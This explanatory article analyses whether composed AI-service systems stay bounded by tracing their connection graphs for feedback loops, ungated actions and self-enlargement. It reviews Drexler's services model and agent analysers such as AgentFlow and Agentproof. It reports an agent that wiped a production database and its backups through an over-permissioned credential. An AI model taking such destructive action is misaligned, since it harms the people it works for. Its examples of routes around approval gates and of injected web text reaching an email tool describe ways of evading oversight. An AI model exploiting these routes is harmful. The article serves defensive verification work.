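# Certifying that a system of AI services is bounded by analysing how its components are connected

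## Bounded AI services and why their connections matter

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program, the standard example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Developers build larger systems by connecting such services to one another and to ordinary software (databases, schedulers, email tools). The larger system counts as bounded only if its running time, resources, effects and retained aims all stay within stated limits, and limiting each component does not guarantee this. Whether the system stays within its limits depends largely on which components can start, call, read from or write to which others. An analyst can draw those connections as a graph and check some of the limits before the system runs.

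Two components are enough to show the problem. A planner takes one job, works on it for at most ten minutes, spends at most a dollar, writes out a result and stops, keeping no memory of the run. A queue holds a list of jobs and starts the planner on the next one whenever the list is not empty. The planner can also add jobs to the queue, a natural permission because big jobs tend to break into smaller ones. Every run still ends within ten minutes. But if *q* jobs are waiting and a run adds *a* new ones, the list then holds *q* − 1 + *a*, and neither component has a limit that keeps *a* below one. If every run adds at least one job, the pair keeps running until someone switches it off or the money runs out.

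Keeping the average number of new jobs low does not bound the pair. Suppose that runs are independent and each adds 0.9 jobs on average. The list then eventually empties with probability one, and a single starting job leads to an average of ten runs (1 divided by 1 − 0.9). But the number of runs the pair might make has no upper limit, even though each part is bounded.

### Drexler's services model

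The idea of building very able AI out of bounded services comes from the researcher Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services, a pool of services that together cover the whole range of tasks, including developing new services. He argued for this picture of advanced AI over that of a single rational agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program, so services can use other services. In his 2018 EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that a service does something that someone supposedly wants, "in bounded time with bounded resources".

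Drexler uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that a highly intelligent system can stay within a small task. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a highly capable system can have a goal as narrow as translating one sentence. A translator may draw on history, chemistry and law, but it remains a function from text to text. Gathering resources or protecting itself from shutdown would help an agent with open-ended goals, but would only slow the translator down, so developers who optimise it for speed and cost will tend to remove such behaviour. Drexler argues that the tasks of running the whole system (consulting users, selecting and configuring services, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading) are also naturally bounded in scope and duration.

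The planner and queue satisfy everything in that argument. Bounding every task on a list does not limit how many tasks there will be or determine which of them can start others. Drexler himself describes tendencies that belong to the whole system and not to any single component. A competitive economy of AI services would, as a whole, acquire resources, preserve its working parts and improve its own technology, because local incentives push each service that way. He calls these tendencies tropisms, by analogy with plants growing towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. That is a reasonable answer to someone who fears a hidden agent, but less so to someone who wants to limit the system's resources, because those grow with or without a will.

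The model also depends on separating development from the product. A released product can be fixed software. Learning happens elsewhere, on data pooled from many running copies, and developers test each new version before releasing it. In the classic picture of a self-improving agent, by contrast, the agent contains the machinery that develops its new abilities. Drexler says that keeping development separate can insulate a component from "perverse feedback loops involving self-modification".

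This is a claim about connections, since it requires every route from a product back to its own code to pass through development and testing. Drexler acknowledges that if new code automatically replaces the old version, it may be natural to call the process self-modification. The same developer service and product can therefore make up either a stable system or a self-modifying one, depending on whether new code replaces the old automatically.

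The system as a whole still has a feedback loop, because AI services help to build better AI services. Drexler accepts that this loop could be open-ended, recursive and fast, but thinks it could still be unproblematic. It produces building blocks (algorithms, architectures, training methods) that need not act on the world directly, and deployed applications are outside the loop. The arrangement's safety therefore depends largely on the loop having no direct connection to action in the world.

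### Emergent behaviour from stable parts

The report briefly warns that stable, optimised components can combine into fully general mechanisms, much as simple logic gates combine into a computer that runs any program. Drexler concludes that some configurations of components "could exhibit problematic emergent behaviors of unexpected kinds". He proposes only that we "expect and encourage" developers to notice and avoid the architectures that produce such behaviour, perhaps with AI helping to analyse proposed designs. He considers this inherently more tractable than confining a self-modifying agent that may be working against the people confining it.

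That comparison seems right but limited, and Drexler supports it by argument rather than by testing either approach. The remedy also relies mainly on developers learning which designs to avoid after some of the systems they build surprise them. Drexler expects small failures to come before large ones, which would give developers time to learn. He gives no procedure for telling in advance whether a new design is one to avoid.

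He does list places where a designer can take hold. Because a structured system has identifiable parts, developers can control what information each part receives and retains, whether it can change, how much computation it gets, and how the parts fit together. They can also duplicate components and monitor the processes between them. A figure in the report names concrete techniques:

- metering knowledge, to limit the scope of what a component has learned;
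- distillation (training a compact model to reproduce a larger one), to limit the quantity;
- restarting from a saved checkpoint, to control what a component retains;
- focused training, to produce specialists, and composition of specialists for complex tasks;
- optimisation, which he treats as a constraint because it penalises wasted effort.

None of these requires insight into how a neural network represents knowledge, which is their main attraction. But most of them act on one component at a time. For example, restarting the planner from a checkpoint after every job clears the planner's state but leaves the queue unchanged.

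Drexler's report doesn't offer a test that separates safe systems from dangerous ones. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe general agents, and elsewhere he says the same of agents and non-agents. He warns that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he includes tightly coupled configurations of research and development components among the places to look for it. He calls for further study of the conditions under which this happens, from two directions. Design-oriented work would guide the building of systems that are as stable, reliable and transparent as they need to be, while agent-oriented work would explore what systems with unintended agent-like behaviour look like. People may also deliberately build adaptive, open-ended agents, such as money-maximisers, which he considers a particularly difficult problem.

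### Roles and relationships

After large language models arrived, Drexler restated the idea in *The Open Agency Model*, with more emphasis on how the components are connected. The paper compares a well-organised AI system to an agency, in the sense of an organisation, rather than to an agent. Generative models propose several plans, and other models criticise and compare them. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, with schedules and budgets, while separate monitors report on progress so that the plan can change. Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) adds that humans choose among the plans, with AI evaluation in support.

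The essay on open agencies cautions that the architecture describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and that a large and arbitrarily able model could fill any role or all of them. In this later version, the limits apply to the role and restrict what its occupant receives, what it may do and how long it has. The 2019 report could easily be read as relying on many narrow specialists for safety. Whether a role can contain a very powerful occupant is a separate dispute, as is Drexler's argument that diverse components would find it hard to collude.

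A commenter under Drexler's essay objected that combining mostly aligned agents does not preserve alignment, citing the pressure to obtain a larger budget. Another reader replied that the agents check one another and leave records, so humans would stop using a model they had caught deceiving them. The commenter answered that the worry was about the overall system, not any single agent. This holds up as a point about structure. If several components each have a limited budget and one of them can grant budget, the limit on the whole system depends on what can request budget from that component and how often.

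The same two readers, though both attentive, also disagreed about where the essay's diagram required human approval. One had assumed that actual people would answer a query at each decision. The other pointed to arrows that ran into evaluation and implementation without passing through the humans, and the first withdrew the objection.

Drexler's more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, takes the same position. In it, operational units carry out bounded tasks with defined scopes and budgets, and the structure of tasks and governance makes the system trustworthy even without a guarantee that every component is reliable. Structure can also make a system of reliable components untrustworthy, as it does with the planner and the queue.

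### Four questions about boundedness

Because no clear line separates agents from other systems, asking whether a system "is an agent" gives an analyst little to check. Boundedness can be split into four narrower questions. Drexler does not list these questions, but his points of control are relevant to all four.

The planner and queue can run without end. Each run is limited, but the limit doesn't cover the route by which one run leads to the next.

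*Can it act on the world ungated?* A gate is a component, often a human approval step, that an action must pass before it can happen. As described so far, the pair has no outward effect beyond using computation and money. An email account would let the planner affect the outside world, unless its messages had to pass a gate before being sent. This question is independent of the first. A planner that runs only once can do serious damage in ten minutes if it holds a company's payment details, while an endless loop with no outside connections mostly wastes electricity.

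An aim can outlast its task if it is written to a persistent store, meaning anything that keeps information after a task ends. The planner retains nothing when it stops, but the queue is such a store. A job in the queue might read "look for a cheaper supplier, then add this job again", and each new planner that runs it would pursue the same aim. *Role Architectures* comes close to this case when it notes that proposing a long-term plan can itself be a short task. The essay recommends using language models episodically, with each task starting from the same fixed model, but acknowledges that tasks are no longer episodic if they can read and write lasting storage. Drexler finds such storage acceptable in focused settings, such as a design service that adds to a library of parts, and suggests keeping the stored contents interpretable so that people can audit them.

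*Can it enlarge itself?* As long as the queue starts one planner at a time, spending per hour is limited, even though total spending is not. If the queue instead starts a separate planner for every waiting job, and each planner adds two jobs as it finishes, 1,024 planners are running after ten rounds, or 100 minutes. A system can also enlarge itself by gaining permissions, for example when a planner can give its successor an email account that the planner itself never had. The question arises in the services model because developing new services is one of the services the model includes.

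### Drawing the connections

Each question depends on whether some route exists through the system, and a directed graph is the usual way to represent routes. Its nodes are the system's components, including the planner, the queue, and a manager who approves purchases. Its edges are arrows from one node to another.

A control edge runs from one component to another that it can call or start. The queue has a control edge to the planner. A data edge runs from one component to another that can receive information from it. The planner has a data edge to the queue because it writes jobs there. Together, these two edges form a feedback path, a route by which a component's output can cause that component to run again. A diagram of control edges alone would not show this path, because its only arrow would run from the queue to the planner.

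*Role Architectures* describes a larger version in a footnote. A company's system reads the internet and gives its outputs to people, some of whom store them at web addresses the system can read. Someone then automates the prompts that send the system back to those addresses, so the public web now serves as the queue.

It helps to keep two graphs. The capability graph shows which capabilities each component holds over the others. A capability, in the computer security sense, is a permission to act on something, such as calling a tool or writing to a store, not a skill. The graph therefore includes the control edges and the permissions to read and write. The dataflow graph shows where information can pass. Edges in the two graphs can point in opposite directions. If a component has permission to read a file, its capability edge points to the file, but the information travels from the file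 to the component.

Reachability means that a path of edges leads from one node to another. If the planner can write to the queue, and the queue can start a mailer that sends whatever text it receives, then the mailer is reachable from the planner, even though the planner has no permission over it. Drexler reasons similarly when he says that controls at the boundaries of components have transitive effects, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however the components encode their messages. If a customer list is withheld from every component that has a path to the mailer, the mailer cannot leak it. He allows that a clever component may infer some of what it was not given, within limits. For example, a component that learned physics without language could not produce a Wikipedia article, however much physics it knew.

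A strongly connected component is a group of nodes in which each has a path to every other. ("Component" here means a group, not a single part.) The planner and queue form one. They can reach the mailer, but it is outside their group if nothing it can start or write to leads back to them. Every loop in a graph lies inside one of these groups, so if an analyst shrinks each group to a single point, the remaining arrows form no loops. The analyst therefore needs to look for endless running only in groups with more than one member and at nodes with an arrow to themselves. If the graph has neither, there is nowhere to search.

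This analysis depends on having the right arrows. The graph should be an over-approximation, which means it includes every connection the system might use. If the planner has write access to the queue, the graph includes that arrow even if the planner is instructed never to add jobs. When a graph like this has no path from planner to mailer, the real system has none either. A path in the graph may be a false alarm, because the system may never use it. Leaving out a real connection is much worse than including too many, because it can lead to certifying a limit that does not hold. Static analysers, which examine a program without running it, are used to get the arrows from a system's code and configuration.

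## Recovering the graph from code and configuration

Static analysers for ordinary software build a call graph by drawing an arrow from the caller to the function wherever a line of code calls a function by name. Agent frameworks are libraries, such as LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, that run the loop of prompting a model and acting on its output. Developers who use them rarely connect components with direct calls. Instead, a developer writes a tool as an ordinary function and adds its name to an agent's list of tools. The framework later calls the function from a general routine that runs whichever tool the model's output names, so the developer's own program contains no call to it.

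A handoff, which passes a job from one agent to another, is even harder to detect. The developer names the second agent in a setting of the first, and an ordinary analyser treats that setting only as a value stored in an object. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, point out that general analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep do not model tool dispatch or handoffs. Giving them the framework's code as well does not solve the problem. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026), which proposes a programming language for agents, explains that execution depends on both the application and the framework, and that neither alone shows the possible next steps or the data each step touches. A tool seems to have no caller in the application's code, while the framework's dispatch routine seems able to call anything.

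The model also chooses its route at run time, but over-approximation mostly solves this problem. If a program offers the model five tools, the analyst draws five arrows and doesn't have to predict which tool the model will pick. The choice becomes an obstacle only when the list of options is unknown until the program runs.

### AgentFlow's graph

Analysers for Android apps and for Spring, a Java framework, met a similar problem earlier, and their developers handled it by modelling what the framework does with each construct. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, extend this method to agents. Their analyser, AgentFlow, published in July 2026, reads a program's source code and builds an "agent dependency graph" with six kinds of node:

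- agents, the units that execute;
- prompts, which set an agent's role, task and constraints;
- models, the language models that agents run on;
- capabilities, meaning tools, remote tool servers and packaged skills;
- memory states, such as conversation histories and session databases;
- control policies, such as human approval, guardrails and permission checks.

In this scheme, a "capability" is something an agent can call, not the permission to call it, so "tool" is less likely to be misread. Three separate sets of edges connect the nodes.

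Component-binding edges are undirected and record how a developer assembled the program. They link an agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory, and a policy to the agent or tool it governs. They also link agents in the same workflow to one another.

Control-flow edges show where execution can pass. Wang and colleagues derive them from triples (*a*, *g*, *t*), in which *a* is an agent, *t* is the agent or tool that it can start, and *g* is the policy guarding the transfer, if there is one. A triple without a policy produces the edge *a* → *t*, while one with a policy produces the path *a* → *g* → *t*, in which the policy is a node.

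Data-flow edges form a dataflow graph in the usual sense. There are six kinds: prompts flow into agents, agents send arguments to tools, tools return results to agents, agents send messages to other agents, agents write to memory, and agents read from memory. The capability graph has no exact counterpart, because permissions are spread across the other two edge sets. Only the direction of the data-flow edges distinguishes permission to read memory from permission to write to it.

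The definition of control flow also requires every triple to start at an agent, so it can't represent a tool or a store starting anything. For example, AgentFlow could represent the queue that keeps restarting the planner as a memory state, with data edges to and from the planner, but it could not include the control edge by which the queue starts the planner. The data edges would still form a loop, but so would those between any agent and any tool that takes an argument and returns a result, such as a calculator, so a data loop alone doesn't show that an agent can be restarted. The graph also has no node or edge for a budget or a turn limit, which makes it more useful for analysing what a system can affect than how long it can run.

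### A research agent two steps from an email tool

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a short program in the style of the OpenAI Agents SDK. A user asks ResearchAgent to search for recent updates and notify someone by email. ResearchAgent has a single tool, for web search, and can hand off to OpsAgent, whose only tool sends email. The email tool runs on a remote server and requires approval every time. The two agents share memory through a session store kept in a database file.

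| In the program | In AgentFlow's graph |
|---|---|
| Web search is in ResearchAgent's tool list | A control edge from ResearchAgent to web search, with data edges both ways |
| OpsAgent is in ResearchAgent's handoff list | A control edge and a message edge from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent |
| The email tool is in OpsAgent's tool list, with approval set to "always" | A control path from OpsAgent through the approval policy to the email tool, with data edges between the agent and the tool |
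| The run uses a shared session | Data edges between the agents and the session store |

AgentFlow builds the graph in three stages. It first recognises framework constructs and traces each name back to its definition, so that the entry in OpsAgent's tool list leads to the remote email tool and its approval setting. This stage produces simple facts, such as Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail) and BranchIf(ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail). AgentFlow then works through the facts one agent at a time, and combines these two into the guarded path from OpsAgent to the email tool. The last stage adds the connections between agents. These include explicit connections, like the handoff, and implicit ones, such as the data path through a store that one agent writes to and another reads from.

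The finished graph shows that ResearchAgent can reach the email tool, although its own tool list contains nothing that acts on the outside world. It also shows that a sentence on a web page can return through the search tool to ResearchAgent, pass to OpsAgent in the handoff message, and end up in the body of an email. Every control path to the email tool runs through the approval policy, but the data edges include no policies, so an analyst who looked only at the data edges would conclude that the text can be emailed without approval. The two edge sets together show that the text can leave the system if someone approves the message.

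### How much AgentFlow recovers

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, of which 3,823 use LangChain or LangGraph. The median analysis took about 14 seconds, and the largest graph had 3,370 nodes and 17,678 edges. They compared it with two other analysers, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on 60 projects, 20 from each of the three frameworks that all the tools support.

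| Analyser | Projects analysed | Agents | Tools | Control edges | Data edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 738 | 314 | 639 | 1,222 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 284 | 35 | 185 | none |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 149 | 54 | 352 | none |

AgentFlow was also the only one of the three to recover memory stores (39) and control policies (60). Its lead on control edges is weaker than it looks, because Agentic Radar failed on 29 projects but found about 11 control edges in each of the 31 it could analyse, roughly the same as AgentFlow. Those 31 projects may not be typical of the sample, so this is only a rough comparison. The data edges are a clearer advance, because they are needed to trace the sentence from the web page to the email.

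These are counts, and a larger count could include more wrong edges. Two of the authors compared AgentFlow's graphs with the source code, but the paper gives no precision or recall for the graph itself. The nearest substitute comes from using the graph to search for prompts that can influence sensitive tools, which flagged 238 projects. The authors checked 100 of the search's reports by hand and judged 73 correct. The path was valid in 98 of the 100, because in 25 of the 27 incorrect reports AgentFlow had only overrated the danger of the tool at the end of the path, for example by treating a read-only database query as harmful.

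In a sample of 100 agents that had privileged tools but no reported risk, AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 16 per cent. Missed risks matter more for a certificate, because it depends on the absence of a path. The main causes were custom wrappers around commands or groups of tools, tools that the program attaches dynamically, and orchestration code that developers had written themselves.

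Wang and colleagues describe AgentFlow as over-approximate, which means its graph should include every possible edge. That is accurate for the model's choices, since the graph includes every tool and handoff the framework would permit. But AgentFlow's rules cover 143 constructs in five frameworks, and it may miss edges where a developer has built something the rules don't cover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is less effective on such code.

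A partial remedy is to record what the analyser could not work out. *Harness Handbook* (2026), which describes a method for documenting agent software for its maintainers, draws a call edge only when it can identify the target, and writes every unresolved call to an audit log. The resulting graph is not an over-approximation, but the log shows where edges may be missing. An analyst who needs a certificate could assume each logged call can reach every component, then read the code and remove the surplus edges one at a time. This would produce many false alarms at first, and it would not help with connections the analyser never noticed.

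*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives some idea of how much remains unresolved. This preprint reports a scan of 67 agent repositories for operations such as running commands, writing files and contacting a network. The scan found 23,866 candidate operations and traced a dependency from a recognised source of input to 41 per cent of them. Some of the rest presumably have no such dependency, while for others the analysis may have failed to trace one that exists. The figures do not separate the two cases.

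AgentFlow can tell which agent may call a tool, but it does not analyse the code inside the tool. Suppose the planner adds jobs by calling a tool named *add_job*, which inserts a row into a database. AgentFlow would find the edge from the planner to *add_job* but not the database write. An ordinary analyser would find the write without detecting that an agent can trigger it. Wang and colleagues suggest combining their graph with lower-level analysis when a task requires both, as a certificate usually would.

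### Agentproof and correct extraction

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph whose nodes are steps in a workflow, such as a model call, a tool call, a routing decision or a human review, and whose edges are the permitted transitions between steps. The graph has no memory nodes or data edges. Agentproof's extractors mostly read the workflow object that a framework builds, which avoids much of the work of interpreting source code.

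How easily an extractor can recover the graph depends on the framework. LangGraph developers declare nodes and edges explicitly, so the extractor has little to infer. In CrewAI, developers supply a list of tasks and a setting that makes the process sequential or hierarchical, and the extractor derives the edges from that setting and the dependencies between tasks. AutoGen organises agents as speakers in a group chat, so an edge means that one agent may speak after another, and a round-robin chat becomes a loop. Google's Agent Development Kit nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping containers, and the extractor flattens this tree into a single graph.

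Xavier and colleagues define a correct extractor as one whose graph has a node for every step in the workflow, no other nodes, and an edge between two nodes exactly when the workflow permits that transition. The edge condition is stricter than a certificate needs, because the certificate is usually still valid if the graph includes edges for transitions the workflow does not permit.

The definition covers nodes and edges but not the labels that identify each node's kind, even though those labels determine which steps count as gates. Agentproof identifies human steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the name, so it would mistake a step called *manager_approval* for a model call and falsely report a missing gate. It would be worse to count a model step as human approval, which would happen with a step called *humanize_reply* if the match is as simple as the paper describes. Xavier and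 colleagues plan to use LangGraph's interrupt markers instead, which show where the framework pauses.

They report perfect precision and recall for nodes and edges in all four frameworks, based on 27 small test cases, with five to eight for each framework. The tests used programmed stand-ins for the frameworks instead of real projects, so they show that the extractors handle the patterns their developers had in mind. They say they have not measured how well the extractors handle the variety of real workflows, and AgentFlow's nine misses suggest that this variety is what makes extraction difficult.

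### Bills of materials for agents

Security teams use software bills of materials, which list a program's packages and their versions. Such a list might show that an agent includes an email library, but not whether the agent can send a message without approval. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an agent bill of materials that adds model weights, training data, system prompts, initial memory contents and connected tool servers. Its sample entry, for a file-management server, includes the directories the server may read from and write to, a version number, a cryptographic hash and the date of the last audit. As of April 2026, the proposal had no ratified standard or prototype.

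AgentFlow can use its component-binding edges to list the prompts, models, tools and memory associated with each agent. On a sample of 100 projects, it recovered 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships between them. Another scanner, Trusera's AI-BOM, produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no relationships. The relationships are the useful part for boundedness because a tool matters only if something can call it.

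AgentFlow listed 565 tools but only 403 links between an agent and a tool, so at least 162 tools had no recorded link to an agent. Developers may have left these tools unused, or AgentFlow may have missed the connections. The inventory also doesn't reliably show which tools an agent can reach, because binding edges have no direction. In the email example, the paper's formula, read literally, would list web search under OpsAgent as well as ResearchAgent, though OpsAgent has no way to hand the job back.

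Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, go furthest towards recording limits. Their format has fields for the maximum number of steps, the agent's level of autonomy, tool permissions, how long memory lasts, which actions need approval, whether the agent can delegate, and whether it has an emergency stop. These touch on all four questions about boundedness. They described 13 open-source agents in this format, then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as removing an approval gate or expanding a permission, and their comparison program classified every change correctly. But the program compared declarations with each other, not with the code, so it would not detect an approval gate that a developer had removed from the code but left in the file. Declarations are therefore best used alongside extraction from the code, so that each can be checked against the other.

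*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph, the Agent-BOM, from running systems. One layer holds the lasting parts, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The other holds what happens during a run, such as goals, context, decisions and actions. Edges between the layers record when an action invoked a tool or wrote to memory. Edges also record when a run updates one of the system's lasting parts, which is directly relevant to whether the system can enlarge itself. In tests on four attack scenarios in OpenClaw, an agent product, the method reconstructed how each attack had spread.

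A graph built from recorded runs contains only the connections that occurred during those runs, so a path missing from it could still appear in a later run. But if a recorded run contains a connection that is missing from the graph extracted from code, the extracted graph is incomplete, and any certificate that depends on the absence of that connection is invalid.

### Where extraction breaks down

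Recovering the graph most often fails when a connection's target is determined only at run time. AgentFlow can follow dynamic routing if the code lists the possible next agents. But if a program reads the next agent's name from a database, or builds its tool list from the user's account settings, the source code contains no such list. The analyst then has to find every value the database entry or settings could take, or draw an arrow to every agent and tool in the system.

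Tools on remote servers add a further problem, because a server's tool list can change after the analysis. Many agents obtain tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. The MCP developer documentation shows a running server changing a tool's description to "Run the weekly report and email it" and then disabling the tool, notifying clients each time. A July 2026 revision of the standard helps a little, because a server's tool list no longer varies from one connection to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but the list can still change from one day to the next. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected successive versions of 515 servers and found that later versions added, removed and replaced tools.

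Fixing a server's version number does not ensure that its tools will keep behaving the same way. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the public registry of MCP servers does not version tool definitions, so the registry does not record a change in what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 to day 77, the same seven tools behaved differently from how they had at the start, although every recorded server version stayed the same. An extractor can establish that OpsAgent is connected to an email server at a given address, but the certificate has to state as an assumption what that server does with a request.

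AgentFlow also excludes finished agent products, such as OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and agents that people assemble in low-code tools. This is a large exclusion. In Claude Code, much of the graph comes from files that each user installs. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) describes plugins made of Markdown and JSON files. Some of these files define hooks, which are shell commands that run automatically at fixed points, and an extractor could reliably draw the arrows for these hooks. Others define skills, which the model usually selects, so the graph would need an arrow to every installed skill.

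*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code loads agent definitions from six places, ranging from built-in defaults to user settings, project settings and an administrator's policy. Later sources override earlier ones. A definition can include a tool list, a turn limit and a permission mode, so opening a different project may change which limits apply. Claude Code also suppresses permission prompts for asynchronous sub-agents, so whether the graph should include a permission gate can depend on how an agent was started.

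Such products can still be analysed. *Agents as Software* (2026) argues that prompts, tool schemas, policies and memory settings are suitable for static analysis because they exist before the agent runs. But an extractor for Claude Code would have to read both the product's own rules and the files on a particular machine. The graph would describe that installation, and the analyst would have to extract it again whenever one of the files changed.

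## Tracing which components can affect the world

Once an analyst has a graph, they can find out what the system can do to the outside world mostly by following the arrows. Determining whether anyone has to approve an action before it happens takes more care.

The analyst first marks the consequential actions, which are those whose effects leave the system or are hard to undo, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it can take such actions, because a credential with excessive permissions makes every tool that can use it consequential. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent in the Cursor code editor, while trying to fix a configuration error, wiped a company's production database and all its backups within seconds. The agent had a credential with more permissions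 than it should have had, and the workflow had no human confirmation step.

The analyst then searches forward from each entry point, which is any node where a run can begin without another component starting it. User messages, timers and queues that start jobs by themselves are all entry points. The usual method is breadth-first search. The program keeps a list of nodes it has reached, follows the arrows out of each one in turn, and adds any node not already on the list, recording which node led there. When there are no arrows left to follow, every marked action on the list is something the system might do. Tracing the records back from an action gives a witness path, a route from an entry point to that action, which a developer can check against the code.

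The search handles each node and each arrow once, so it is fast. Xavier and colleagues ran all of Agentproof's structural checks on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second.

### A gate in a five-node graph

Suppose a company's purchasing system has an inbox for requests, a planner, a manager who approves purchases, a payment tool, and a retry queue that repeats failed payments. The graph has five arrows:

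- inbox → planner, because a new request starts the planner;
- planner → manager, because the planner submits purchases for approval;
- manager → payment tool, because an approved purchase goes ahead;
- planner → retry queue, because the planner can write to the queue;
- retry queue → payment tool, because the queue starts payments.

A search from the inbox reaches the planner, then the manager and the retry queue, then the payment tool. It might return the witness path inbox → planner → manager → payment tool, which is the route the developer intended. But the search records only one route to each node, so this result doesn't rule out a route that avoids the manager.

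The analyst tests the gate by deleting the manager and every arrow into or out of it, then searching again. The payment tool is still reachable through the path inbox → planner → retry queue → payment tool. Deleting the manager removes only the paths that pass through it, so the second search reaches the payment tool exactly when an ungated path exists.

This system would pass a check that a human step exists somewhere in the graph. It would pass even if the manager approved only holiday requests and had no connection to payments. The developer can fix the system by sending retries to the manager instead of straight to the payment tool. The second search then ends at the retry queue.

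A data edge runs from the planner to the queue and a control edge runs from the queue to the payment tool, so the search has to follow both kinds. Agentproof would miss this path because its graph has no data edges and only one entry node. An analyst using Agentproof would have to add the queue by hand.

Deleting the whole gate can also hide a fault in how the system handles a refusal. If the developer has mistakenly connected the manager's "rejected" branch to the payment tool, every path to the tool still runs through the manager, so the system passes. A stricter test deletes only the manager's "approved" arrow. Any payment that remains reachable can happen without approval.

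### Agentproof's checks

Agentproof applies six structural checks to a workflow:

| Check | The workflow passes if |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | The entry node has a path to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | Every node that the entry can reach has a path to some exit |
| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge |
| Router shape | Every edge out of a routing step has the label "conditional" |
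| Human gate | The graph contains at least one human step |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node names at least one tool |

Most of these checks test reliability. In one sample workflow that sorts incoming email, the developer forgot to connect a drafting step to the sending step. Agentproof reports the route by which an ordinary message reaches the drafting step and gets stuck there. The exit checks show that a run can always finish, but they don't guarantee that it will.

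The human gate check is the weak test that the purchasing system passes. Agentproof offers the stronger test as an option, in which the user lists the sensitive tools and the analyser deletes every human node and searches from the entry. Declaring tools matters here because the search identifies sensitive tools by name and can't recognise a tool node without a name.

Xavier and colleagues suggest running the checks before every deployment, in a build pipeline that contributors cannot alter, so that the checks also catch someone who deliberately adds a branch that bypasses an approval step. The researchers haven't tested the checks against anyone trying to evade them.

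### Approval before every payment

Even with a gate on every path, one approval may cover several payments. Suppose the developer of the purchasing system removes the planner's access to the retry queue, so only the payment tool can write to it. The queue still starts retries directly. Deleting the manager now cuts the payment tool off from the inbox, so the system passes the gate test. But after one approval, the payment tool and the queue can start each other repeatedly, and a retry may repeat a payment that seemed to fail but went through.

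Catching this requires a rule about order, which an analyst can write as a finite automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur. The rule that each payment needs its own approval takes three states:

- *unapproved*, the starting state, which changes to *approved* when the manager approves;
- *approved*, which changes back to *unapproved* when a payment happens;
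- *violated*, which the machine enters if a payment happens while it is in *unapproved*, and never leaves.

The analyst combines the graph and the automaton into a larger graph, called their product, in which each node pairs a component with the automaton's state on arrival there. A search of the product begins at (inbox, unapproved) and continues through (planner, unapproved) and (manager, unapproved). The manager's approval changes the state, so the search reaches (payment tool, approved). The payment changes it back, which leads to (retry queue, unapproved) and then (payment tool, unapproved). The next payment breaks the rule, so the search has found a witness path. The number of pairs to visit is at most the number of nodes times the number of states, which is 15 for these five components and three states.

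Agentproof builds the product automatically from rules in a small language. Its rules can forbid an event, require one event to follow another (optionally within a set number of steps), or require a condition to hold until something happens, and users can combine rules with "and" and "or". The language has no operators for the past, so it cannot directly require approval to come first. The sample rule for software deployment requires approval to follow the deployment, when the software is already live. By the paper's definition, that rule's automaton registers a violation only if a second deployment happens before the approval, so a workflow that deploys once and ends without seeking approval would pass. This is a limitation of the rule language, since an automaton that requires approval before deployment is just as small.

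### What Agentproof found

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each. Five workflows (27 per cent) had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an unreachable exit, one had a wrongly labelled router edge, and one had a tool node with no tools. Ten workflows (55 per cent) failed when the policy required a human gate.

Xavier and colleagues say they wrote the workflows themselves and included known bad patterns for the tool to detect, so neither figure is an estimate of how common such faults are in real systems. The 55 per cent also comes from the weak check, which counts workflows with no human step at all. It would therefore leave out the purchasing system, and it includes some workflows that arguably don't need a human step. They report 75 per cent precision for this check, with one false alarm. That implies that three of the ten were clear violations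 and that they considered the remaining six debatable.

Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies about order and generated ten random runs of each workflow. The product search found the violations of forbidden-tool and follow-up rules that appeared in those runs. It also found a missing review step on a path that none of the runs took. Finding violations on untested paths is the main advantage of searching the graph over testing the system. However, the search also follows paths that the system's routing conditions would never allow, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how many false alarms this causes.

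### Faults that the arrows don't show

Chen and colleagues collected 861 developer bug reports from 13 agent frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how a developer had connected the steps. Only about a quarter were visible in the arrangement of nodes and edges. The rest depended on what a step or a shared store does when the workflow runs.

A typical example is a lost update, where two steps running in parallel write to the same shared variable and one value overwrites the other because the developer hasn't specified how to merge them. The graph looks correct, with two arrows into one store. If one of the values were a manager's refusal, the workflow could pass the gate test and still lose the refusal.

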